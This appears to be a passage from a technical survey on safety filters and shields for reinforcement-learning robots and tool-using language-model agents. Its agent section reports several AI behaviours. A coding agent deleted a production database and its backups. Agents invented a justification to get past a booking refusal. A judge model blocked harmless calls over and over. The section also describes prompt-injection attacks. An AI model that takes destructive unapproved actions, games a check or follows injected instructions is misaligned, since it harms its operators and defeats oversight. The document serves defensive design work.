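Soft actor-critic, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, did badly partly because it attributed the safe results of the filter's corrections to the unsafe actions that the robots had proposed. For example, if a robot proposed driving into an obstacle and the filter steered it around, the algorithm learned as if the proposed action had led to the safe result. Implicit Q-learning learned only from the actions the robots carried out, which prevented most of the collisions when there were three robots.

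The filter had also kept the robots away from near-collisions, so the training data had no examples of escaping one. This mattered more with 16 robots, where both methods led to a collision in every episode. Distillation addressed this by generating artificial near-collisions and training the policy to copy the filter's responses. The policies trained with soft actor-critic alone still reached almost all their goals, so an operator who looked only at task success would have missed the danger.

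The delivery robot could develop the same dependence if an engineer retrained it behind the shield and credited its proposals in the same way. If someone then switched off the shield while the stairwell was still open, the robot might continue to B after going to A to collect a parcel.

Agents can depend on action masks too. Zabounidis and colleagues trained agents with exact masks and then removed the masks. Average scores on Craftax fell from between 30 and 46 to −0.9, and scores on a simpler maze task fell from about 1 to between 0.1 and 0.3. Scores fell much less when they also trained the network to predict which actions were possible and replaced the exact masks with its predictions. The effect varies between tasks. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, agents still behaved usefully in a small strategy game after losing their masks.

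A policy's dependence on the filter matters less if the filter stays in place. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary overrides. But an engineer who plans to relax a rule should first check whether the policy was trained with that rule in force, and test the policy under the relaxed rule in a simulator.

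### Why intervention counts are misleading

The number of interventions is a poor measure of how much performance the policy has lost. A robot that goes back and forth between E and F never triggers the shield, but it doesn't deliver any parcels either. Under the rule "never enter A or B", the shield may intervene once at S, after which the robot completes the detour without further loss. In tests by Stolz and colleagues, lighter vehicles also triggered more interventions without performing worse.

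Making the smallest possible correction at each step does not always minimize the total correction. In *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026) simulated a drone flying past two obstacles from 100 starting points. With an ordinary barrier-function filter, which made the smallest possible correction at each step, the squared corrections added up to an average of 200.5 per flight. A second filter, which used a learned estimate of future corrections, reduced this average to 101.3. In one flight, the second filter changed an opening command that the ordinary filter accepted, and the total was 93.6 instead of 218.0.

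Many small corrections can therefore add up to more than a few early ones. Yet the drone reached its goal safely in every flight with either filter, so halving the total correction did not affect whether it completed the task. For the delivery robot, it is more useful to compare the number of deliveries with the maximum the detour allows, which is one every five moves.

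## Ways to keep a shielded policy useful

The delivery robot that goes back and forth between S and A always has a safe route to G, and the engineer has to get it to take that route. Some remedies act when the shield blocks a proposal, some act later in the same run, and others must be in place before the policy is deployed. The first kind is the easiest to add to a finished policy but fixes the least.

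### Choosing the replacement action

If the policy ranks its actions, Alshiekh and colleagues' shield uses the highest-ranked one that the rule allows. If the rule blocks every ranked action, the shield uses a safe action fixed in advance, regardless of the task. For continuous motion, filters usually pick the safe action nearest to the one the policy proposed, on the assumption that a small change does little harm to the task.

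Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared ways of changing unsafe actions on two standard control tasks, balancing a pendulum and steadying a quadrotor. Replacing an unsafe action without trying to stay close to the proposed one did better on average than masking or moving to the nearest safe action. But those agents trained with the method in place, so they could learn what each replacement would lead to. A policy that has finished training cannot learn this, so the choice of replacement matters more.

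*CS-Pi* (Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani, 2026) tested finished policies on obstacles they had not been trained to avoid. The policies use flow matching, which starts from random noise and refines it into a short sequence of movements. Different noise can produce different routes, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. Redrawing the noise until the sequence is safe keeps the policy's own style of movement, but it takes very long if safe sequences are rare. Changing an unsafe sequence to the nearest safe one is quick, but the policy might never produce the resulting movement itself, and the arm may miss the object it is reaching for.

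CS-Pi combines the two. It finds the nearest safe sequence $a_c$, measures how far away it is ($\delta$), mixes in fresh noise $\varepsilon$, and runs the policy again from the mixture:

$$a_n=n\,a_c+(1-n)\,\varepsilon,\qquad n=\frac{k}{k+\delta}$$

The constant $k$ sets how strongly the result stays near $a_c$. The farther a draw was from safe, the more noise it gets, so an almost safe draw changes slightly, while a very unsafe one may lead the policy to switch to a different route. The loop repeats until a draw is safe. If none is safe after a set number of attempts, CS-Pi can fall back on the nearest safe sequence.

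The table shows results from 150 simulated tasks in which an arm took a cube from a shelf.

| Method | Safe and successful | Collided | Reached the cube | Network calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 3% | 80% | 75% | 240 |
| Redraw, up to 100 times | 35% | 39% | 68% | 8,745 |
| Nearest safe sequence | 55% | 6% | 59% | 240 |
| CS-Pi | 81% | 3% | 85% | 271 |

Choosing the nearest safe sequence prevented most collisions but often moved the arm away from the cube as well as the obstacle. On a real arm, CS-Pi succeeded in 11 of 20 runs and the nearest safe sequence in 8, which is too small a difference to be strong evidence that CS-Pi is better. In a simple two-dimensional navigation task, both succeeded in at least 99% of runs, so CS-Pi's extra work only helps on harder tasks.

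A filter can also take account of what each correction will cost later. *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* (2026) measures the size of a correction by how quickly the policy's Q-value falls in each direction. Suppose a robot proposes 1 metre per second forwards and 1 sideways, and a wall running diagonally ahead limits the sum of the two speeds to 1. The nearest safe action halves both. If the Q-value is nine times as sensitive to forward speed, the weighted filter solves

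$$\min_{d_1,d_2}\ 9d_1^2+d_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad d_1+d_2=1$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the cuts in forward and sideways speed. The solution cuts them by 0.1 and 0.9, and the weighted loss is 0.9 instead of 2.5. The paper proves that, when the Q-value is a quadratic function of the action, this one-step correction gives the safe action with the highest Q-value.

Choosing the safe action with the highest Q-value is less reliable when a rule is added after training, because the policy's Q-values don't account for the new rule. The action that looks best may lead straight to another block. Bhattacharya and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in CS-Pi, which cannot recover if the policy commits to a sequence that is safe now but has no safe continuation.

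None of these methods helps the delivery robot. At A it has only one allowed move, so every method sends it back to S. The mistake happens at S, where the shield allows the move the robot chooses and so doesn't replace it.

### Handing the run to a planner

LiveSpec, the system by Khandelwal and colleagues that lets operators edit rules during a run, switches to a search algorithm when the policy stops making progress. Each active rule is a test on the current state and a proposed action. The system combines these tests into an action mask, which limits the policy to actions that pass them all. If the policy reaches the same state for the third time, the system switches to A\*, a standard search algorithm, which looks for a route to the goal using only actions the mask allows and stays in control until the run ends.

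With this system, the delivery robot would move from S to A and back twice. On its third visit to S, the search would take over and find the detour. The delivery would take nine moves and earn $0.9^9\approx0.39$, compared with 0.59 for going straight to C and 0 for the endless loop. On the next delivery, the policy would be back in control and waste the same four moves.

An edit takes effect almost at once. In 75 trials, applying an edit and taking one step took 0.55 milliseconds on average, and less than 0.93 milliseconds in 95% of trials. The mask is this fast partly because it checks each action by itself, without the backward computation of a formal shield. The engineer would therefore have to write the delivery robot's rule as "never enter B", because a rule against moving into X would not stop the robot at A from entering B.

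Khandelwal and colleagues tried three settings in each of three small domains: a warehouse, a block-stacking task and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

| Domain | Setting | Steps by the policy | Steps by the search | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | No constraints | 8 | 28 | Yes |
| Warehouse | Rerouted | 10 | 28 | Yes |
| Warehouse | Blocked | 2 | 198 | No |
| Blocks | No constraints | 3 | 0 | Yes |
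| Blocks | Rerouted | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| Blocks | Blocked | 3 | 15 | No |
| Sokoban | No constraints | 8 | 0 | Yes |
| Sokoban | Rerouted | 15 | 0 | Yes |
| Sokoban | Blocked | 15 | 17 | No |

Without the search, the learned policy failed in both constrained warehouse settings. The policy was not strong to begin with, since it needed the search even without constraints. The paper is inconsistent about whether the blocked warehouse is feasible. It describes only the six solved settings as feasible, but also states that search alone solves both constrained warehouse settings. If the second statement is correct, the combined system failed in a setting that search alone could solve.

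The search requires a model of how actions change the state, and the computation it requires can grow exponentially with the length of the route. Counting visits works best when states repeat exactly. A robot with continuous position and speed could circle for hours without returning to exactly the same state, so an engineer would have to group nearby states or measure progress another way.

### Shields that push towards a goal

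Instead of handing over control, a shield can gradually make the policy more likely to choose the actions it needs. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues) does this with a strategy template, which a program computes from a model, a safety rule and a goal. The template picks out three kinds of action:

- **Unsafe actions**, which the robot must never take. For the delivery robot under rule 1, this is the move from A to B.
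- **Eventually avoided actions**, which it may take only a limited number of times. If a robot must eventually park at its charger for good, leaving the charger is one.
- **Must-recur groups.** If the robot keeps returning to a position where such a group is available, it must keep taking one of the group's actions. For the delivery robot, the move from S to C forms one group, and each forward move along the detour forms another.

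At each step, the shield starts from the policy's probability $\mu(a)$ for each action and adjusts it:

$$\mu''(a)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } a \text{ is unsafe}\\ \mu(a)-\eta\,n_a & \text{if } a \text{ is eventually avoided}\\ \mu(a)+\eta\,n_H & \text{if } a \text{ is in the must-recur group } H\\ \mu(a) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $n_a$ is how many times the robot has taken $a$, and $n_H$ is how many times it has passed up group $H$ since last using it. The enforcement parameter $\eta$ sets how quickly the pressure builds. The shield then replaces negative values with 0, rescales the rest to sum to 1, removes any action whose probability is at or below a threshold $\theta$, and rescales again.

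Suppose that at S, the delivery robot's policy assigns probability 0.99 to moving to A and 0.01 to moving to C, with $\eta=0.5$ and $\theta=0.05$. On the first visit, the move to C falls below the threshold, so the robot goes to A. The probability of moving to C then rises to 0.34 on the second visit, 0.51 on the third and 0.60 on the fourth. If the policy completes the detour from C, the robot makes about 2.2 trips to A on average before it delivers. On the 39th visit, the move to A would fall below the threshold, so the robot is certain to move to C by then.

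A goal such as "eventually reach G" has no most permissive shield, so someone has to decide how long the robot may delay reaching G. With STARs, the operator does this by setting $\eta$ and $\theta$, and can change them during the run. A low $\eta$ changes the policy little, while a high $\eta$ intervenes more and suits situations such as an alarm. The method needs a policy that gives every action some probability. If the policy is certain to choose an unsafe action, the safe actions all have zero probability and rescaling can't raise them, so the shield first adds a small amount to every action's probability.

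The paper proves that, if the model is right, a run satisfies both the rule and the goal when it starts in the safe region, which here contains the states from which both are achievable. When the operator adds a goal, the program computes a template for it and combines this with the existing one, resolving any conflicts. The proof still applies only if the run is inside the combined safe region when the update happens, meaning that the robot can satisfy everything together from where it is. A robot that can always retrace its steps meets this condition for most new goals. New prohibitions are harder to accommodate, as when an operator forbids the robot at A to return to S.

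A second theorem states that, with suitable $\eta$ and $\theta$, the shielded policy's discounted reward can come as close as desired to the original policy's, assuming every state is in the safe region. That assumption suits an extra errand, which the robot can postpone until it has collected the most important rewards, but not an open stairwell, where the rule removes the route that earned the reward.

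The best evidence that this kind of shield helps a trained policy comes from a simulated lunar lander. Anand and colleagues trained a policy to land safely anywhere, then placed a landing pad at random and added shields without retraining. The safety shield blocked moves that would take the lander out of the area or onto the ground outside the pad, and STARs also pushed it towards the pad.

| Shield | Landed on the pad | Average steps to land there |
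|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| Safety only | 31% | 8,082 |
| STARs | 87% | 4,650 |

These figures come from 200 random starts and a well-chosen enforcement parameter. The shield's model was a 60-by-60 grid that recorded only the lander's position, although the full state has eight variables, and it assumed that each engine command moved the lander exactly one cell. The proof therefore does not apply to the real dynamics. A rough model can evidently work for pushing towards a goal, since a push in roughly the right direction still helps and the shield can correct it at the next step. It is much more dangerous for a safety rule, because one wrong step can cause a failure that the shield cannot correct.

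The guarantee holds on a finite model, but the computation takes longer. Computing the shield for a simulated kitchen with up to 2.2 million states took about an hour.

### Policies that take the rules as an input

A policy that receives the active rules along with its position can turn towards C on its first visit to S. LiveSpec supplies these rules as a list of ones and zeros in the policy's input. Each training episode uses a random selection of rules, so one policy learns to work under many of them. In Sokoban and the block-stacking task, this policy solved the rerouted settings without search.

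The policy can respond only to rules that the encoding can express and that resemble those in its training. Khandelwal and colleagues used six sets of rules per domain and do not claim that the policy handles arbitrary new rules. The failure in the constrained warehouse also shows that a policy can be given the rule and still fail to find a permitted alternative.

*CORMA* (2026) reports a related weakness in policies that take several safety budgets as inputs, each limiting the total harm from one hazard. A policy that processed all the budgets through one general-purpose network still earned high rewards under unfamiliar combinations, but it did not reliably stay within the budgets. Using a separate component for each constraint improved compliance. However, the unfamiliar budgets differed only slightly from those used in training, and adjusting the limit on a known hazard is a much smaller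 change than adding a previously unidentified hazard.

InteR-VLA's varied demonstrations avoid this problem by teaching several ways to do the task without specifying any hazard.

### Training behind the filter

An engineer who knows the rule before training can put the filter between the policy and the environment from the start. As Oh and colleagues prove, this need not cost any reward in the long run if the filter $\phi$ is maximally permissive. When the policy proposes $a$ in state $s$, the filtered environment responds to the filter's output, $\phi(s,a)$:

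$$P_\phi(s'\mid s,a)=P(s'\mid s,\phi(s,a)),\qquad r_\phi(s,a)=r(s,\phi(s,a))$$

The filter does not change the actions of a policy that never proposes an unsafe one, so that policy earns the same return with or without the filter. The best filtered policy therefore earns at least as much as the best safe policy, and it cannot earn more because every action it carries out is safe. If training ends within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in the filtered environment, the filtered policy is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe return.

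In tests with a simulated car, a filter that simulated coming to a stop prevented every violation during training, and agents trained with it matched or exceeded the final returns of agents trained without a filter.

Most experiments published since 2024 suggest that a policy performs better under a safety filter if it was trained with one, and several compare this approach with adding the filter after training. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) had a simulated drone follow a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond its permitted area. A policy trained without the filter scored an average of 222 when it was free to break the limits and 200 once the filter was on. One trained with the filter scored 214, so at least 14 of the 22 points lost were avoidable, although results varied a lot between runs. On a real drone, the policy trained without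 the filter averaged 264 out of a possible 375, and the one trained with it averaged 316.

The drone training also penalized the policy for each correction, in proportion to the correction's squared size. With a light penalty, the policy came to depend on the filter, and removing the filter cut its return from 214 to 31. With a penalty ten times as large, its return was 211 with or without the filter, though it still broke the limits without it. *CBF-RL* (2025) combines a filter with a similar reward during training so that a robot can later run without the filter. For a hazard discovered late, such training is probably more useful for teaching the policy to avoid corrections than for letting it run without the filter. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, the filter changed a drifting car's steering heavily at first and much less by the end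 of training.

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap with a simulated car that had to circle quickly without leaving its area. The car earned 19.2 when its policy trained through a learned filter and 9.0 when the policy trained without it. On a simulated humanoid walking near protected areas, the filtered policy kept 97% of the unfiltered return and stayed out of those areas in 99.95% of runs, compared with 80% without a filter.

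The difference between training with a safety filter and adding one afterward is clearest in a contest, where an opponent can exploit hesitation. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, simulated four-legged robots raced to reach each other's end of a field and lost at once if they fell, left the field or caused a collision. Robots trained with a filter won 76.5% of their games. Adding the same filter to four kinds of policy trained without it made them safer, by up to 22 percentage points, but changed their win rates by no more than 7.4 points, and the best of them won 53.5%. In a second version, where one robot attacked and the other defended, adding the filter after training cut the win rate of the strongest of these policies from 68% to 46% without making it any safer.

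### When the filter changes after training

The optimality theorem requires the same filter in training and use, so it does not cover a filter that changes later. Oh and colleagues note that the filter can be reused for new tasks only while the environment and the set of failures stay the same.

The delivery robot is a counterexample, because training behind one filter does not protect its policy when the filter later changes. While the cover was on, a maximally permissive filter for "never enter X" would have blocked nothing, so the robot in effect trained behind one. Its corridor route was optimal, as the theorem says. If the operator then adds "never enter B" with the cover still on, only the filter changes. The policy's return drops from 0.729 to 0, although the best safe return is 0.590.

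The old policy stays optimal if the new rule only adds restrictions and never blocks anything the policy does, because the policy's return is unchanged and a stricter rule cannot raise the best possible return. An engineer can check this by running the policy with the new shield in a simulator and counting interventions. If the shield never intervenes from any starting point, the policy does not need retraining.

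Relaxing a rule may raise the best possible return above what the policy earns. The policy may also start taking proposed actions that the old filter replaced, and its training contains no data on their outcomes.

Guarantees that training will converge need a fixed filter for a similar reason. A learning algorithm estimates the value of each action by averaging over many attempts, which assumes that the same action in the same state keeps having the same effects. If the filter changes during training, the earlier attempts come from what is in effect a different environment. For instance, moving from S to A is worth $0.9^3\approx0.729$ before the block. After the block, the robot has to return to S and take the detour, seven moves in all, so the same move is worth at most $0.9^7\approx0.478$. Averaging the two values gives an estimate that is wrong both before and after the block. Krasowski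 and colleagues likewise assume that transition probabilities do not change over time.

Some methods, including the one in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, change the filter during training. Zhang and colleagues train the filter and the policy together but hold the filter fixed during each policy update. When they trained a new policy behind the finished filter, the car earned a reward of 18.5, compared with 19.2 under joint training, so a designer who wants the simpler guarantee of a fixed filter loses little reward in that task.

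One way round this is to include the active rules in the state the policy receives. If the pattern in which the rules change stays the same, the environment is then fixed again, and the policy can learn a separate value for each case. This covers only rules that appear in training.

### When to retrain

No standard test tells an operator when to stop relying on workarounds. Khandelwal and colleagues expect lasting changes to the environment to require retraining, but they leave the question of what should trigger it to future work. A rough comparison of costs is still possible. Let $J(\tilde\pi)$ be the return with the shield and the best available workaround, $J^*_{\text{safe}}$ the best safe return, $N$ the number of runs before the rule is likely to change again, and $C$ the cost of retraining and testing in the same units. Retraining is worthwhile if

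$$N\,\bigl(J^*_{\text{safe}}-J(\tilde\pi)\bigr)>C$$

This is optimistic, since it assumes that the new policy will reach the best safe return.

For the delivery robot, it is easier to count moves. With the search planner as a workaround, each delivery takes nine moves instead of five. If retraining and testing use as many resources as 10,000 moves, they break even after 2,500 deliveries, or 25 days at 100 deliveries a day. If maintenance staff will replace the cover on Friday, the operator should accept the extra moves. If the stairwell will stay open, retraining makes sense unless the engineer can store and reuse the planner's route, which takes fewer resources.

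If the robot's return is already close to the best it can safely achieve, retraining can improve it only slightly, and the operator should look for improvements in the rule or the building instead.

If the rules change often, each retrained policy may be out of date before it has been useful enough to justify the training. In that case, it is better to retrain once, giving the policy the rules as an input and varying them widely across training episodes. If a single rule is likely to last, the engineer can train a new policy with the new shield active, keep that shield fixed until training ends, and leave the old policy running with its workaround in the meantime.

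## Shields for language-model agents that use tools

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions by writing text. Some of that text is a tool call, which names a piece of software and supplies its arguments, such as an email to send or a database query to run. The program runs the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next step. The model is the policy, and the operator often cannot retrain it because another company owns it. The operator can add a rule to the model's instructions, but the model may not follow it.

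A program can list all of the delivery robot's moves because there are never more than two to choose from, but no action mask could list every possible query to an agent's database tool, which accepts any string of text. The backward computation can't be run either, because no one has a model of what each query would do to a company's servers and customers. Most shields for agents therefore assess a call using its text and the calls before it.

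The problem is easier in one respect, because a software agent can usually wait an hour for a person's answer without doing harm, while the delivery robot has to move at every step.

### From proposal to next step

In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which provides software to car rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent encountered a credential mismatch in the staging environment, where developers test changes, and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. This erased the database and its backups in nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* adds that the hosting company's interface required no confirmation, the backups were on the same volume as the live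 data, and the agent's access token worked across environments.

Suppose the operator of a similar agent responds by adding a rule that a person must approve any destructive command on a production database (one that customers use). The agent then tries to delete a table of bookings.

1. The model writes a call to the tool `run_sql`, with `prod-main` as the database and `DROP TABLE bookings` as the query.
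2. The shield parses the call into a tool name and arguments. The query is itself code, so the shield parses that too and finds a command that deletes a table.
3. The shield evaluates the rules for `run_sql` on these values.
4. The shield allows the call, blocks it, asks a person, or replaces it with another call, such as one that renames the table.
5. The result or the refusal message becomes part of the model's input, and the model writes its next call.

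*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks tool calls because an agent acts on the outside world only through them. A call also has a fixed structure, unlike the model's reasoning. A language model can use the explanation in a refusal message to change its plan, whereas the robot's policy receives only a new position when the shield overrules it.

### Coded rules on tool names and arguments

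Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a list of conditions and a response. The new database rule could look like this:

```
rule @approve_destructive_sql
trigger run_sql
check
    is_production_database
    is_destructive_cmd
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

An engineer writes each condition as a short Python function. A rule can ask the user, stop the agent, run a fixed action, or have the model re-examine its plan.

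Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on RedCode-Exec, a set of 750 risky instructions for coding agents. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Another 58 came from two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the requested flaw. Excluding these, the rules flagged about 91% of cases. The researchers then reviewed the flagged programs as a user would and let 58 of them run as harmless. About one approval request in six was therefore unnecessary, even though every instruction was risky. The share of unnecessary requests would probably be higher in ordinary work, where most instructions are harmless.

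In a second test, the agent controlled a simulated household robot. The rules prevented every hazardous task, while the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Evaluating the conditions took one to three milliseconds, and an average run lasted 10 to 25 seconds. The researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the hazards in the tests, so these results show how well AgentSpec handles known hazards.

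A Progent policy is also a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool when the arguments meet a condition. For example, one rule allows the agent to send Slack messages only if the recipient is `alice`. The shield applies the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. This default matters when the possible actions are endless. An AgentSpec rule set lists dangerous actions, so it lets through any dangerous call that nobody thought of, whereas Progent lists the calls a task needs and blocks all others, harmful or not.

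Writing such a list by hand for every task would take too long, so Progent has a language model write it from the user's request and update it as the agent learns more. This creates an opening for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. Progent therefore passes each update to a solver. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, the new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

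$$A(P')\subseteq A(P)$$

Any other update needs approval, so an attacker who fools the model still cannot widen the agent's permissions unnoticed.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks of such attacks. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. In these tests, the system approved every policy update automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies instead, no attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so the reviewer had little work.

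The agent in these tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted more attacks on its own, so Progent had fewer left to block. With that model, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it.

### Temporal rules over the history of calls

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a sequence of calls can be harmful even when each call is ordinary on its own. An agent may have good reason to read a customer's file and good reason to email an outside address, but sending the email right after reading the file could be a data leak. A rule that checks each call separately cannot detect such a sequence.

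Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, enforce written company manuals on agents. Their system translates a manual into temporal logic and adds conditions on the arguments. In a travel-booking example, the agent must check the distance between two cities before booking a trip:

$$\neg\,\text{booked}(x,y)\ \mathrm{W}\ \text{checked}(x,y)$$

W is the weaker version of "until", so an agent that never books does not have to check the distance. The shield tracks each route separately, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal.

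MENTOR then builds a game in which the agent chooses tool calls and the environment chooses their results. As in the STARs method for trained policies, a program computes a strategy template for this game. In each state, the template marks the calls that would break a rule or make a later violation unavoidable, and the calls that bring the agent closer to finishing its duties.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) checks liveness rules, such as "every opened file must eventually be closed", only after the run ends. MENTOR blocks the `done` call, which an agent must make to finish, while a duty is unmet. This prevents the agent from stopping early but doesn't ensure that it ever does the work. In the main experiments, the shield let the agent stop after 25 calls even if a duty was still unmet.

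Other systems use different languages for similar rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) records messages, calls and results in a graph and evaluates rules written in Datalog, a logic language for querying data. A call goes ahead only if the rules allow it and none denies it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) applies its rules while the model is still generating the call. MENTOR can do this too, by setting the probability of forbidden tool names to zero. This is an action mask applied to fragments of words. It requires the model's probabilities, which companies that sell access to their models often do not provide.

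### A second model that judges against written policy

Some policies are hard to express as conditions on a tool call's arguments. Applying "Do not post content that could embarrass the company" requires judgement, so some shields have a second language model read the policy and assess each action.

The simplest judge receives the whole policy and the agent's actions and returns a verdict. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) instead extracts rules from policy documents and groups them by the action they govern. Each rule has a description in words, a temporal formula and a list of yes-or-no facts. For a rule about deletion, one fact might be whether the user asked for it. When the agent proposes an action, the judge looks up the relevant rules, establishes the facts from the history using search and checking tools, and runs code to test each formula.

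The final verdict depends on weights that the system learns from examples. Each rule has a weight $w$, and a probability model scores acting against not acting. If the action breaks a single rule that not acting would satisfy, and nothing else differs, the difference in probability is

$$\frac{1-e^{w}}{1+e^{w}}$$

A rule with a weight of 2 gives $-0.76$, and one with a weight of 0.1 gives $-0.05$. If the operator sets the threshold at $-0.1$, the shield blocks an action that breaks the first rule and allows one that breaks the second. Weights reduce false alarms from badly extracted rules, but they also let through some actions that break a rule. The operator would need to make sure that a rule about deleting live data has a large weight.

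Chen and colleagues tested judges on recorded runs of web agents, including runs where attackers had manipulated either the agent or the web pages it visited. The table shows the range across the two types of attack.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Safe runs flagged | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the whole policy | 73–76% | 7–8% | 6–7 s |
| GuardAgent | 81–85% | 11–14% | 59–62 s |
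| ShieldAgent | 90–92% | 4–6% | 31–34 s |

ShieldAgent was the most accurate but took about half a minute per run. In a second test, it checked an agent's actions as they happened and gave the agent feedback. On GitLab, a site for managing code, the share of completed tasks that complied with policy rose from 23% to 51%.

### The three kinds of check on one benchmark

Anand and colleagues compared several shields on MANTRA, a benchmark of office and customer-service tasks that come with written manuals. A run counted as a success only if the agent finished the task and followed the manual. The table shows results averaged across four open-weight models and four domains. The delays are for the two fastest models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4.

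| Shield | Type of check | Successful runs | Delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 46% | None |
| AgentSpec | Coded rules | 51% | Too small to measure |
| Progent | Coded rules that a model updates | 46% | 11–44 s |
| DynaGuard | A second model as judge | 36% | 1.3–2.7 s |
| MENTOR, refusal messages | Temporal and argument rules | 65% | Up to 0.3 s |
| MENTOR, masked tool names | Temporal and argument rules | 63% | Up to 1.7 s |

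The comparison probably favours MENTOR, because the same researchers created it and the benchmark, and because Progent is meant to stop attacks, not to enforce procedures. But MENTOR also did well on AgentOrca, a benchmark from another group, where its refusal messages raised the share of banking tasks that Gemma 4 got right in all five attempts from 33% to 80%.

The agents did worse with the judge than with no shield, mainly because it stopped them from finishing their tasks. In one run, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless look-ups, because it wrongly required the user's confirmation for each one. The agent kept repeating the same few calls, much as the delivery robot goes back and forth between S and A.

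Correct refusals can cause the same problem. In one task, a user requested a business-class flight that the manual did not allow, and the agent should have booked economy. AgentSpec's rules blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs but did not suggest an alternative, and in 5 runs the agent booked nothing. MENTOR's refusal message suggested the same booking in economy class.

A severe response to violations can also backfire. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on multi-step procedures. Blocking a call with a warning, but allowing it if the agent repeated it, improved compliance for five of the models. Ending the run after three violations of the same rule was the worst setting for four of the seven, because the agent had no chance to recover. Letting a repeated call through may be acceptable for a missed step in a procedure, but it would not protect a production database.

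### What the database rule catches

The operator can try the new rule on a list of calls before relying on it.

| Call | Shield's response | Should a person approve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the bookings table in production | Asks a person | Yes |
| Delete expired login sessions in production, as happens every night | Asks a person | No |
| Delete a table in staging | Allows it | No |
| Run a script that deletes the production bookings | Allows it | Yes |
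| Delete the production storage volume through the hosting company's interface | Allows it | Yes |

The last call destroyed the PocketOS data. The rule applies only to `run_sql`, so it would not have stopped the incident that prompted it.

A better rule is based on the harm, the loss of production data, and covers every tool that can cause it. For the storage volume, the engineer adds a rule on `delete_volume`. The shield should check the hosting company's records to see what the volume contains, because the agent may be wrong about which environment it is working in. Scripts are harder to check because their text can hide almost anything. The engineer can block any script that nobody has reviewed, or give the agent a database account that cannot delete production data. The restricted account is probably the better protection, because it works even if a call never reaches the shield. Shi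 and colleagues note that Progent misses calls to tools built into the agent when it runs as a separate program between the agent and its external tools.

The nightly clean-up needs an exception that covers only expired rows in the sessions table. Without one, someone has to approve the same harmless command every night and may stop reading the requests.

In Progent, the operator could add the rule as a generic policy, which applies to every task. The language model that writes the task-specific rules cannot override it.

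### How the agent can replan

If the agent tries to delete the volume under the improved rule, the shield could return this message:

> Blocked: delete_volume("vol-17"). This volume holds the production database and its backups, so an engineer must approve its deletion. The task concerns staging credentials. Suggested next call: read_config("staging").

The message identifies the call, the reason and an allowed next step. The agent can read the staging configuration, find the mismatch and request a new credential. If it still proposes deleting the volume, an engineer can review the request while the agent works on something else.

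A refusal message should not reveal what the agent could write to get past the rule. In the flight-booking task, the booking tool itself rejected business-class requests with a message that they required an urgent business need, and agents without a shield often invented such a need. The shield should therefore get approval directly from a person, not through an argument that the agent fills in, and the approval should cover only the exact call that the person reviewed.

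The engineer can also add a rule about the history, so that the agent cannot delete a volume $v$ until it has verified a backup stored elsewhere:

$$\neg\,\text{delete}(v)\ \mathrm{W}\ \text{backup\_verified}(v)$$

The condition should require that the check succeeded within the past hour, not just that the agent ran it. Without the time limit, one successful check would satisfy the formula permanently, so the agent could delete a volume whose last good backup was a year old.

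### Which guarantees carry over

A coded rule still gives a firm guarantee about individual calls. If every call passes through the shield, and the shield parses each call the same way the tool does, no call that matches a blocking rule will run. This holds whatever the model writes, even if an attacker has manipulated it. Progent's guarantee covers the whole run, because the agent's permissions can never grow without approval.

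MENTOR comes closest to a formal shield, because it blocks calls that would make a later violation unavoidable. However, its game tracks only what the rules mention, such as whether the agent has checked a distance. It does not track what is stored on a server, so if the manual does not mention storage volumes, deleting one is a safe move in the game. The proof therefore covers only compliance with the manual and does not cover other consequences.

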